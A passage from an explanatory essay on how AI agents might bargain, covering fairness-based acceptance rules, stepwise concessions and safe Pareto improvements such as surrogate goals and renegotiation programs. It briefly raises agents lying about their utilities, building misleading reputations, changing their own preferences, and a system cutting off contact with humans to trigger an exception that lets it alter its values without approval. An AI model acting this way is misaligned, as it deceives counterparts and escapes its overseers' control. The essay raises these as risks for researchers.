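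DiGiovanni's point is convincing for an unprecedented bargain, but the parties to high-stakes negotiations may often have dealt with each other before. Two national AI projects could first make many smaller agreements under similar conditions and gradually raise the stakes. This would bring them closer to the situation Kalai and Lehrer describe, although an agent that expected a much larger bargain later could use the small ones to build a misleading reputation.

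### What might make agents converge

Two firms' agents would be most alike if they were copies of the same model, since they might then share a decision theory, starting beliefs and ways of modelling a problem. Each firm would still have to verify that the other was using an unmodified copy. A firm could also gain by secretly binding its own copy to a demand of 60, but if both firms did this, they would get nothing.

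Models from different developers may also become alike because they learn from much the same human writing, in which an equal split is the most familiar way to divide something. Experiments are needed to determine how closely models with shared training match each other's choices. Shared training seems most likely to help models agree when they are dividing 100 identical units, and least likely when each side can describe a different outcome as equal.

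Competition might also select for a particular decision theory. Supporters of functional decision theory often say that agents who follow it do better than agents who follow causal decision theory. Their main example is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave a small visible prize behind. Functional agents leave the small prize and get the large one, while causal agents take both the small prize and the closed box, which is usually empty.

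*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* doubts that this gives functional agents a lasting advantage. A causal agent that expects to face the predictor can commit beforehand to leaving the small prize, which causes the predictor to fill the box. A reader objected that a causal agent that keeps making such commitments has in effect become a functional one. The reply was that these commitments help only when others can observe them and respond. When two agents make demands without seeing each other's commitments, neither gains from having committed to a modest demand, so competition needn't favour modest demands.

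Training may push in the opposite direction. The same essay cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, under some assumptions, a common type of reinforcement learning can settle only on policies that imply taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Such a policy must remain the best choice in the causal sense once the agent knows it is following that policy. Always staying flexible fails this test in the 60–40 example, because an agent that is sure its copy is flexible does better by binding itself.

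Selection could act on bargaining behaviour directly, but which behaviour succeeds depends on who else is bargaining. In the 60–40 example, binding is advantageous only while fewer than 20 per cent of agents do it, so it spreads below that share and declines above it. Competition among these agents therefore preserves a mixture of policies instead of producing a single one.

Greater intelligence might not lead agents to a shared division either. Soto points out that a more capable agent will find it easier to beat a human at Go, but not a copy of itself. As all agents become more capable, they get better both at coordinating and at getting a little more for themselves. Coordination might improve faster, but that needs its own argument. Early systems may also have to commit before they reach that stage, so the first step of the convergence argument could fail as well.

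Even when selection produces a stable custom, two groups can end up with different customs. In the Nash demand game, a population in which everyone demands 50 is stable. The earlier mixture, in which two-thirds demand 40 and one-third demand 60, is also stable, because a newcomer that demanded 50 would average only 33 units while the others average 40. If an agent from the first population met a random agent from the second, each would be following a policy that had done well in its own population, but they would deadlock one time in three.

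## Policies that penalise unfair demands

Two agents that disagree about what division is fair can make incompatible demands, however capable they are, but each can decide in advance how to respond when the other asks for too much. An agent that accepts any offer gets almost nothing from an opponent that knows this, while refusing every unfair offer loses the whole surplus whenever the opponent won't offer more. Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed an intermediate policy, in which an agent decides what division is fair and accepts a worse offer with a probability just low enough that the other side gains nothing by making it.

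### The acceptance rule

Two agents are dividing 10 dollars, and the responder thinks 5 each is fair. The other agent demands 6. If the responder accepted with probability 5/6, the other agent would get 6 × 5/6 = 5 dollars on average, the same as from a fair split. The responder therefore accepts slightly less often, which makes demanding 6 slightly worse than demanding 5.

Tom Shlomi gives a general formula in the comments on *Abadarian Trades*, an essay by Udell (2022). If a fair deal is worth Y to the other side and the deal it demands is worth a larger amount Y′, the responder accepts with probability

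Y/Y′ − ε,

where ε is a small margin. The table ignores the margin.

| Other agent demands | Chance that the responder accepts | Other agent's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 |

A responder that refused every offer below 5 would get nothing in the last four rows. People in ultimatum experiments often refuse low offers outright, so they give up more than they need to for the same protection.

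Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, applies the rule to threats as well. In one game of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves loses 1. If both swerve, they get nothing, and if both go straight, they lose 100 each. A fair arrangement is to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth 2 to each driver. Now the other driver commits to going straight. If you swerve with probability p, the other driver gets

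5p − 100(1 − p) = 105p − 100,

which is less than 2 as long as p is below about 97.1 per cent. So you can give in 97 per cent of the time and still leave the other driver worse off than with the coin toss. This costs you about 4 units on average, compared with 1 if you always gave in and 100 if you never did.

Following the rule leads to much larger losses against an opponent that has little to lose. If the other driver would lose only 4 units in a crash but you would still lose 100, you could swerve at most two-thirds of the time without rewarding the threat, and you would lose about 34 units on average.

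### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

Yudkowsky's proposal assumes an idea of fair division that the two sides may not share. In the earlier example of dividing 100 units, A demands 66.7 by Nash's solution and B claims 38.2 by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so their claims total more than 100. B thinks A deserves only 61.8, so B accepts A's demand with a probability just below 61.8/66.7, or 92.7 per cent, and the deal fails about 7 per cent of the time.

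If B makes the demand instead, A has to use B's utility, which is the square root of B's units. A should therefore accept with a probability of about √33.3/√38.2, or 93 per cent. If A mistakenly compared the units, it would refuse about 13 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as necessary.

When both agents use the rule and can negotiate over the result, Shlomi suggests that each should end up with slightly less than the other considers fair for it. A would get about 61.8 units and B about 33.3, and the remaining 5 would go to waste.

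The agents lose more as their standards of fairness diverge. If A thought it deserved 90 units and B thought A deserved 30, B would refuse A's demand two times in three. Udell notes that agents would avoid some of this loss if they all recognised the same formula as the obvious one, such as the Shapley value, which rewards each party according to its average contribution to the joint gain.

Agents could also revise their standards when too many deals fail. A commenter on Samin's post argues that without revision the rule could be almost as bad as never giving in, because real negotiations involve far more than one sum of money. The commenter also worries that an agent willing to revise could be exploited again. Samin replies that two agents with as little in common as humans and aliens probably should not revise their standards, and certainly not towards asymmetric ones.

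### Learning agents with different norms

Stastny and colleagues studied this problem in 2021 with small neural networks, far simpler than today's language models. They trained agents separately and then paired them, as might happen if two companies built negotiators without consulting each other. In the coin game described earlier, some agents learned to maximise the pair's total reward, while others learned to maximise the total minus a penalty for inequality. Both kinds also learned to punish a partner that seemed to be cheating.

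A score of 1 meant a pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two standards, and a score near 0 meant cooperation had failed. Pairs in which both agents maximised the total scored 0.82. Pairs in which one agent maximised the total and the other also cared about inequality scored 0.12. Agents sometimes punished a partner they mistook for a cheat when it was trying to reach an outcome that was fair by its own, different standard.

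Agents also disagreed when nobody had specified a standard. In the repeated concert game, agents trained with a different learning method settled on different concerts in separate training runs, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate with each other. Separately trained agents did cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could follow either standard. When such an agent recognised that its partner was following a different standard, it picked again at random from its own list of standards, and it punished only what it judged to be real cheating. It scored 0.69 when paired with an agent that only maximised the total. In the repeated concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no standard in common.

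An agent that accepts both standards ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. A company that expects to meet such agents could therefore gain by giving its own agent only the standard that favours it. If two companies do this with different standards, their result returns to 0.12.

Stastny and colleagues also prove that some of this loss is unavoidable. In the case of A and B, the proof rests on the assumption that two agents following B's standard are in equilibrium. If A's policy could get more than 61.8 units from an agent following B's standard, one of the two could profit by switching to A's policy, and B's standard would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, B can get no more than 33.3 units from an agent following A's standard. These limits match the outcome Shlomi recommends. An agent that is more accommodating than this gives others a reason to exploit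 it.

### Concessions that cost both sides

An earlier proposal, in Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), does not use chance. In his example, two agents play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's code. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. The first agent thinks 12 each is fair, but the second thinks it should get 13 and the first 11.

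If the first agent accepted 11 for itself and 13 for the second, it would be rewarding the second for its claim. It can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second, because the second would have done better by agreeing to 12 each. The second agent can accept this deal for the same reason, since the first gets less than the 11 that the second considered fair. Both agents dislike the deal but prefer it to 8 each.

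To find such a deal, each agent lists the outcomes it would accept, starting with its own idea of a fair one and getting worse for both sides at every step. An agent might start with 100 for each side, then accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Unless one agent has a very skewed idea of fairness, the two lists should meet before either agent gives up.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalises the scheme and gives an example in which full cooperation is worth 1 to each player and mutual defection is worth nothing. Each player thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which a player falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other get 0.1 less than 0.8. By symmetry, both get the same amount u, where

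u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u).

Solving this gives u ≈ 0.77. The players lose 23 per cent of what they could have had, but they avoid a complete breakdown.

Suppose the first player exaggerates by claiming 1.2 and allowing the second only 0.6, with the same penalty of 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. The first then gets about 0.75 and the second about 0.55. The exaggeration leaves the second player much worse off, but the first also loses a little, because the second concedes less as its own outcome gets worse.

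In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed removing the extra penalty, so that each player gets what the other thinks it deserves. Both players in the example would then get 0.8 instead of 0.77. This wastes less, but a player loses nothing by exaggerating. The first player could claim 1.2 and still get 0.8, while the second fell to 0.6. If both exaggerated this much, both would get 0.6.

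Exaggeration becomes profitable if some opponents are pushovers. Yudkowsky answered that the penalty must therefore be steep enough to outweigh what an agent could gain from the few who accept a skewed standard. The margin ε in the acceptance rule involves the same choice. In the 10-dollar case, an agent that demands 6 will meet some responders that always accept and others that follow the rule:

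- If rule-followers accept 82 per cent of the time, demanding 6 pays once more than 7 per cent of responders are pushovers.
- If they accept 75 per cent of the time, it pays once more than a third are pushovers.
- If they never accept, it pays only when more than five in six are pushovers.

A lenient rule saves more of the surplus when two agents honestly disagree about what is fair, but it deters exploitation less well when some agents give in to everyone. Developers would have to choose how lenient to make the rule without knowing how common such agents will be.

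### False reports and repeated offers

An agent can also exploit the rule by lying about what a deal is worth to it. In the 10-dollar case, the proposer might falsely claim that carrying out the deal will cost it 4 dollars. The responder would then think the surplus was only 6 dollars and a fair split was 3 each, so it would be certain to accept a demand for 7 dollars, believing that 4 covered the cost and 3 was the proposer's gain.

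Kokotajlo raised this problem in the comments on Udell's essay. Shlomi accepted it, but replied that every bargaining solution that always reaches an efficient outcome has the same weakness. He cited a proof that the only solutions immune to such lies are lotteries among rules that each either let one party dictate the outcome or restrict the choice to two outcomes. He also thought agents could often estimate each other's utilities well enough, particularly when they can put a price on everything at stake.

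AI agents might try to get a better deal by changing their preferences instead of lying about them, or by building successors with different preferences. Shlomi proposes bargaining with a changed agent as if it still had its original preferences, and with a successor as if it had its creator's, which requires knowing the agent's history. Kokotajlo said he worried less about dishonesty because, in the cases that concerned him most, AI systems could read each other's minds, including the records of how they came to be. If they can, lying is a smaller problem than disagreement about fairness.

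A proposer can also exploit repeated offers if the responder judges each one separately. It could first demand 9 dollars, which the responder would accept about 56 per cent of the time, and ask for 5 if refused. The proposer would average about 7.20 dollars and the responder 2.80. Samin suggests refusing early offers, explaining the policy, and applying the rule only to the proposer's final offer. But a proposer may honestly improve its offer, for instance because its alternative turned out worse than it expected. A responder that always refused to reopen talks would lose such deals, and it may be unable to tell honest revisions from bluffs.

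*Probabilistic Negotiation* also objects that random acceptance can't get a rational opponent to offer more than a fixed minimum would, and that it tempts over-optimistic opponents to gamble on unfair demands. Both points seem right. The advantage of random acceptance is that it saves part of the surplus when an opponent makes an unfair demand anyway.

### Opponents that do not respond to the policy

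The rule deters unfair demands only if opponents take it into account when they choose what to demand. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that an opponent facing this or any other commitment to be fair may instead commit to a high demand and expect the other side to adapt.

A commenter on Samin's post applies this to threats, where the target wants to be known for resisting, the threatener wants to be known for never backing down, and neither has an obvious claim to go first. Another commenter adds that an agent can send a representative with no authority to change the terms, as companies do when they have customer service staff deal with angry customers.

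Samin replies that the rule treats a committed opponent like any other. When the opponent committed and whether it sent a representative make no difference, because a demand for 6 dollars still earns less than 5 on average. The opponent would therefore be foolish to make the commitment. A comment on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, answers that this is foolish only if the opponent knew about the rule. The opponent may have committed earlier, when it had good reason to expect a different policy.

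An agent dividing 100 units might believe that nine in ten opponents will accept a demand for 60 and that the rest follow the rule. Demanding 60 is then worth about 59 units on average, compared with 50 for a fair split, so the agent commits to it. If it meets a rule-follower, the deal fails about one time in six. That is much better than certain failure, but when the bargain concerns a successor's goals or a possible war, a one-in-six chance of failure could still be catastrophic.

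Stepwise concessions could avoid this danger by letting even two stubborn agents reach some deal, but only if both sides agree to use them. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* gives an example with two AI systems: Friendly, which shares human values, and Clippy, which does not. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if the alternative is a fight, and it doesn't expect to lose much from a fight anyway. It therefore refuses to use stepwise concessions, since Friendly might demand more if it knew that a clash could no longer lead to the worst kind of conflict.

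For example, suppose Clippy demands 60 units and thinks Friendly is 90 per cent likely to take the remaining 40. If a clash leaves both with nothing, Clippy expects 54. If a scheme of concessions left each side with about 40 after a clash, Clippy would expect 58 as long as Friendly behaved as before. But if the scheme made Friendly insist on 60 half the time, Clippy would expect only 50. Clippy gains by joining the scheme only if it thinks Friendly will then insist on 60 less than 30 per cent of the time.

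Friendly could solve this by committing not to demand more when Clippy joins than it would have otherwise. Both sides would then gain from the scheme, if Clippy could trust the commitment. To do so, Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded in a negotiation that never took place, perhaps after Friendly had spent a long time thinking and learning. The solution also depends on what Friendly infers from Clippy's decision, since a willingness to join might suggest that Clippy is afraid of a fight.

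## Safe Pareto improvements: lowering the cost of conflict without settling the division

In the earlier example, Clippy refuses to join a scheme that would soften a clash because Friendly might then ask for more. Suppose the two could soften the clash while each kept its demands exactly as they were. Both would then do at least as well as before, whatever they had planned to demand, and neither would have to accept the other's idea of fairness. Researchers call this a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. (Strictly, some parties may only do as well as before.)

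A safe Pareto improvement starts from whatever the agents would have done anyway, rather than from a division that an agent considers fair, as the policies in the previous section do. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, roughly describes the idea as reducing the costs of conflict while committing to bargain as if those costs had not changed. The agents may still make incompatible demands just as often, but they lose less when they do.

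### A dispute over a desert

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, which chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to send the army or only the country's leader. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both commissions will send armies. If both also demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

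The parliaments could try to agree on a division beforehand. But if each thinks its own commission has an 80 per cent chance of winning the whole desert peacefully, no division will give both what they expect.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution is to change the commissions' instructions. Each commission may now send only its leader, and must treat a confrontation between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions therefore see the same choice as before, with the same rewards and dangers. If Aliceland would have won the desert with its army, it should now win it with its leader. If the countries would have gone to war, their leaders now argue in the desert instead.

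The parliaments only have to believe that the commissions will treat the two situations alike. They don't have to agree on who deserves the desert or predict what the commissions will do. Each instruction must also depend on the other country giving the same instruction, since otherwise Bobbesia could send its army against Aliceland's leader. A contract could enforce this condition, or the countries could use programs that read each other's code.

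### Surrogate goals and simulated conflict

A surrogate goal is a goal added to an agent so that threats target that goal instead of what the agent's principal cares about. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by Oesterheld and the term to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann.

Suppose an extortionist threatens to wipe a company's customer records unless the company's AI agent pays 10 units. Losing the records would cost the company 100 units, and the attack would cost the extortionist 5. The agent pays 70 per cent of the time, and the extortionist attacks whenever it refuses. On average, the company loses 37 units and the extortionist gains 5.5.

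The company now builds a successor agent that also cares about a useless file of random numbers. The successor is as likely to pay to save this file as the old agent was to save the records. If deleting the file would cost the extortionist only 4 units, the extortionist does better to threaten the file than the records. It gets paid as often as before and loses less when the agent refuses, so it gains 5.8 units on average. The company still pays 7 units on average, but it loses nothing of value when the extortionist carries out the threat.

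The company is no better at resisting extortion than before. If the agent paid less often to save the file, the extortionist would go back to threatening the records. The agent can keep its values as long as it can show that it will respond to threats against the file as if the file mattered to it. The extortionist may doubt this, but DiGiovanni suggests that the cost saving could compensate it for the risk.

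In a simulated conflict, the parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if the talks fail they accept the result of a simulated war. Suppose AI systems A and B dispute 100 units of computing power. A would win a real fight 60 per cent of the time, and the fight would destroy 20 units. Fighting is therefore worth 48 units to A and 32 to B on average. If they simulate the fight instead and the winner gets all 100 units, these averages rise to 60 for A and 40 for B.

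*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) describes a version in which parties that already agree on A's chance of winning can skip the simulation and hold a lottery with the same odds. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

### A token game of Chicken

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how two players could do something similar without changing anyone's goals. It starts with a game of Chicken in which the second player can also concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, whatever the first player does. The second player would always do better by swerving, so it never concedes.

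The players agree to play a token game first. Each privately writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and they reveal their choices at the same time. These choices then determine what they must do in the real game and how much one pays the other.

| What the players write | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | How they produce the token payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real crash; otherwise both swerve |
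| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

Each original payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. No payoff has fallen, and every payoff below 5 has risen. This is possible because the option to concede creates a total of 8 units to share, compared with at most 6 in ordinary play.

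The new game is just as dangerous as the old one in the sense that matters for the players' choices. Let q be the probability that the other player dares. In the original game,

- daring is worth −9q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 14q;
- swerving is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q.

Daring is better when q is below 1/6. The same threshold holds in the token game, where daring is worth 5 − 7q and swerving is worth 4 − q. A crash is less harmful there, but a player also gains less by daring successfully, because swerving has a better outcome too.

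Simply making the crash less harmful can leave both players worse off. If each player lost 2 instead of 9 when both dared, and nothing else changed, daring would be better whenever q was below 0.4. In the equilibrium where both players behave alike, each would dare 40 per cent of the time instead of about 17. Each would get 2.2 on average, compared with 2.67 in the original game and 3.83 in the token game.

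The players could also remove the crash entirely and take 4 each when both write "dare". Both would then always dare and get 4. But a player that thought the other would swerve in the original game expected to get 5, so it would refuse to join. Players who disagree about how the original game would have ended will accept the token game only if it remains somewhat dangerous.

### Do agents play matching games alike?

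All of this assumes that agents play two games the same way if the games have the same strategic structure. Two games have the same structure if, after players rule out options that are always worse than another, the remaining options can be matched so that multiplying each player's payoffs in one game by a positive number and adding a constant gives its payoffs in the other.

The assumption holds for an expected-utility maximiser with fixed beliefs. The scale of its utilities is arbitrary, so it makes the same choice in both games if it assigns the same probabilities to the other player's choices. But those probabilities may differ between the games. Chicken has several equilibria, and a rational player could expect its opponent to dare in the original game but swerve in a token game with lower stakes.

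Experiments with people give some reason to doubt that players would treat the token game like the original. Players in Roth's lottery-ticket experiments bargained differently over prizes in dollars than over prizes in chips, although the games are equivalent in Nash's theory. People also care about gaps between payoffs. When one player dares and the other swerves, the gap is 4 units in the original game of Chicken but only 2 in the token game, where a player that resents being behind might therefore swerve more readily.

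AI agents could satisfy the assumption more reliably than people do, because a developer could have an agent work out its move in the original game and then make the matching move in the token game. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study a related arrangement in which players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default and commit to act on that information. They show that a safe Pareto improvement then exists whenever the original game could end wastefully after the players have ruled out inferior options.

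Even if agents play the two games alike, a player that can commit to a token game might also be able to commit to daring whatever the other player does. The token game is better for that player than the original, but the player might do better still with some other commitment. DiGiovanni attributes a version of this objection to Oesterheld, who calls it a gap in the justification for the method.

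### How often safe improvements exist

To see how widely these methods apply, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 1. They then searched each game for safe Pareto improvements. The table gives the percentage of games in which they found one, and the percentage in which both players could gain.

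| What the players can commit to | An improvement exists | Both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed agreement | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| New instructions for representatives | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| A token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| A token game, with players able to destroy some of their own payoff | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| A token game with payments between the players | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Payments allow the method to work in many more games, but in most of these additional games only one player gains. The other player has no reason to refuse the arrangement, but also no reason to put effort into it. Random payoffs are also a poor guide to real disputes. A dispute that could lead to war probably involves more avoidable waste than a game with random payoffs, so the method might work more often where it matters most.

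Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a scheme that involves an outsider. In the same game of Chicken without the option to concede, the players' payoffs total 6 units in every outcome except a crash, where they lose 18 between them. The players sell the outsider a security that pays 24 units if both write "dare". If both do, they swerve in the real game, which gives them 6 units in total, and pay the outsider 24. They end up 18 units down, as they would after a crash, but the 24 units go to the outsider instead of being destroyed.

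If the buyer expects each player to dare a sixth of the time, the security is worth 2/3 of a unit. The players split this price, which raises their average total from 5.33 to 6, the most the game can produce. The scheme works in almost any game whose total payoff can vary. But the buyer must have no influence over the players, and the players must not learn the price until they have finished playing, because a high price would suggest that the buyer expects a crash.

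### Promises that others can check afterwards

Surrogate goals and new instructions for representatives require one party to see how the other's agent makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for safe Pareto improvements that rely only on promises whose violation others can observe. Courts and reputations can enforce such promises even between people, whose minds nobody can inspect.

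Their main example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway opened by melting sea ice. Each can send its navy or make a diplomatic announcement. If one sends its navy and the other makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If both send their navies, they go to war and each gets −10. Each country might expect to get 5, but the largest total available is 7, so no fixed agreement can satisfy both.

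They can instead play a token game that turns each payoff v into 0.6v + 2. The winner still gets 5, but the loser now gets 2 instead of nothing. To produce these payoffs, the countries hold a lottery between outcomes in which one of them controls the whole seaway, including the part inside the other's territory. Neither country would ordinarily risk claiming that much, but full control is worth more in total than control of the disputed part alone. By the formula, war costs each country 4 instead of 10. (The paper's own table has 5.5, which doesn't fit the formula.)

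Everyone can see what the countries wrote, how the lottery came out and whether the countries obeyed it, especially if they use a public source of randomness. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a fast method for finding token games of this kind. They also study disarmament, in which players promise not to take certain actions. In a large game, a computer may take impractically long to find a safe improvement that uses disarmament.

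### Renegotiation programs

Agents that submit programs able to read each other can build a safe improvement into the programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues call these renegotiation programs. Each contains an ordinary bargaining program, its default, and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it uses its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both used their defaults.
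3. If the result would be wasteful, it proposes a particular outcome that is better for both.
4. If the other program proposes the same outcome, both carry it out. Otherwise, they act as their defaults would have done.

DiGiovanni gives an example in which two agents bargain over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share, while the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same incompatible demands, but both then propose to fight for control without doomsday devices. They still fight, and one will probably lose badly, but they avoid the worst outcome.

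DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent never expects to do worse by putting its default inside a renegotiation program, under the mild assumption that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The agent gains if the other program proposes the same improvement, and otherwise the other program treats the agent as it would have treated the default.

### Rival improvements

The agents may propose different improvements. In the dispute over computing power, fighting was worth 48 units to A and 32 to B. A might propose a lottery that gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning everything, while B proposes a fair coin toss. Both agents prefer either lottery to fighting, but each prefers its own by 10 units. If each insists on its own lottery, they fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognised this difficulty in 2022 and called it the SPI (safe Pareto improvement) selection problem.

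The random games give a rough idea of how often the problem arises. When a plain token game could help, the players had a conflict over which one to use in about 35 per cent of cases. In the rest, they had the same favourite or only one of them could gain. When the players could only give representatives new instructions, they had a conflict in about 3 per cent of cases. Payments tended to make the conflicts harder to resolve, because players who can pay each other can also argue about the payments.

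DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program lists all the fallback outcomes it would accept after a clash, instead of proposing just one, and the list can depend on the other program. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an efficient outcome from the overlap.

The earlier meeting example shows which outcomes an agent can safely list. Each person gets 3 in their favourite slot (slot 1 or slot 2) and 1 in either of the others, so each person's least preferred efficient outcome gives them 1. After a clash, the first person's program lists every outcome that gives the second person exactly 1 and the first anything from 1 to 3, including lotteries between slots. The second person's program does the same with the roles reversed. The only outcome on both lists is 1 for each, so they meet in slot 3.

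The first person's list gives the second no reason to provoke a clash. The second person could always have got a payoff of 1 by accepting slot 1, and can't get more than that from this list by holding out. If the first person had also listed outcomes worth 2 to the second, the second might have gained by holding out.

DiGiovanni and colleagues use this to prove a general theorem. Under their assumptions, each agent expects to do at least as well with a program that accepts such fallbacks as with one that doesn't. Because an agent could be indifferent between the two, the theorem also assumes that an indifferent agent will include the fallbacks. If all the agents use such programs, each gets at least as much as in its least preferred efficient agreement. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this guarantee can't be any higher in general, because agents with certain beliefs would have no reason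 to accept fallbacks that offered more.

This helps more when a clash would be worse. When two agents divide 100 units, each one's least preferred efficient agreement gives everything to the other. If a clash only means that they fail to close a deal and both get nothing, the theorem guarantees them no improvement. But if a clash means a war in which each agent loses 50 units, the theorem guarantees that neither ends up below zero. As Macé and colleagues point out, two parties that would both rather give in to any demand than be annihilated will avoid annihilation.

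It also depends on demanding conditions. The agents must choose their programs independently, know each other's payoffs and be certain that every commitment is genuine. They must also believe that listing fallbacks won't make others bargain harder against them. DiGiovanni defends this last condition by imagining an agent that withdraws its fallback from anyone who bargains harder because of it, which removes the reason to do so.

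DiGiovanni then raises two problems with this defence. First, an opponent might not examine the program closely enough to notice the condition, and might demand more from any agent known to use safe improvements. Second, the published program offers its fallback without the condition, which leaves it open to exploitation. He thinks the program can be repaired fairly easily, but wants to confirm this formally.

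### Cheaper conflict and higher demands

The main difficulty with all these methods is that an agent with less to fear from a clash may demand more, just as people with insurance sometimes take more risks. A renegotiation program leaves its default's demand unchanged, but whoever chooses the default may pick a tougher one because the program will make any clash less harmful.

In the earlier 60–40 example, an agent gains by binding itself if the other is less than 20 per cent likely to do the same. If renegotiation leaves each agent with 30 units after a clash, that threshold rises to 50 per cent. An agent that thinks the other is 30 per cent likely to bind itself would therefore stay flexible without renegotiation, but would bind itself if renegotiation were available. Renegotiation would then leave a flexible opponent with 40 units instead of 50.

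Agents will therefore want assurance that agreeing to a safe improvement won't lead the other side to raise its demands. DiGiovanni describes two forms this assurance might take.

Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part in the safe improvement. The counterpart then loses nothing by taking part, because refusing would not have lowered the demand. This condition holds automatically in the setting of the 2024 theorem, because the agents choose their programs independently and renegotiation programs keep the default demand.

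An agent has foreknowledge independence if it makes the same demand it would have made had it known in advance that its counterpart would not take part. An agent can have participation independence without foreknowledge independence. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known in advance that the counterpart would refuse.

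The agent with the 30 per cent estimate could easily end up in this position. It expects everyone to renegotiate, so it binds itself to 60. It then meets an agent that has also bound itself but doesn't renegotiate, and both get nothing. If it had known this, it would have stayed flexible and taken 40. The invention of a safe improvement has made this conflict worse, even though the agent never raised its demand in response to anyone's participation.

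DiGiovanni says the precise argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is still unclear, though some researchers consider it important. Participation independence seems to be enough to persuade a counterpart to join once demands are fixed. Foreknowledge independence matters more for whether the existence of these methods harms anyone, particularly agents that don't use them.

It is also much harder to ensure. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's worry about someone who plans to have an AI manage their resources in 20 years. If they know that the AI will use surrogate goals, they might make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how they train it. A company could therefore end up with a more aggressive negotiator without ever deciding to exploit anyone, and an outsider would struggle to prove that this had happened.

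The order of events can help prevent recklessness. If the company in the extortion example gives its agent the surrogate goal first and then lets the agent choose its bargaining policy, the agent has no reason to become reckless, because losing the file of random numbers is as bad for it as losing the records. If the company instead chooses the policy first, knowing that only a worthless file will be at risk, it has a strong reason to be tough.

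This could also make verification easier. To verify participation independence directly, a counterpart must check what the agent would have demanded in a negotiation that never happened. If the agent has a surrogate goal and full control of the negotiation, the counterpart might need to check only that the goal is real. DiGiovanni lists this as a question for further research.

### How early commitments could rule these methods out

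An agent that has committed to demand 60 units and fight if refused can't later replace the fight with a simulation unless its commitment allows that. Such hasty commitments are the most obvious way to lose the option of a safe improvement. A commitment can also leave an agent free to use a safe improvement but give others a reason to refuse it, for instance if the agent fixed its demands while expecting clashes to be harmless.

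Safety rules could have the same effect. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, and the system would remain exposed to threats against what it valued. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult humans, and thinks this would add little risk. Developers would still have to make sure the system couldn't use the exception to change its values for other reasons, or trigger it by cutting off contact with humans.

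DiGiovanni accepts that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any special help. This is a reasonable expectation, since every party gains by definition and a capable system should notice a chance to avoid pointless destruction. For the same reason, he sees no clear motive for a system with bad goals to sabotage research on these improvements.

But he doesn't think this outcome is overwhelmingly likely. Macé and colleagues note that skill at bargaining doesn't follow automatically from other kinds of intelligence, and that a system might become powerful without needing it. The systems that make the first important commitments may also be less capable than those that have to live with them.

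DiGiovanni's agenda therefore includes testing whether AI models endorse commitments that would rule out safe improvements, and whether they suggest such improvements when these would clearly help. It also includes research on which early decisions are dangerous, and preparations for handing some of the theoretical work to AI assistants. DiGiovanni and his colleagues have found current models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe improvements, even when given a lot of background material. He describes this finding as anecdotal.

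## How today's AI systems negotiate

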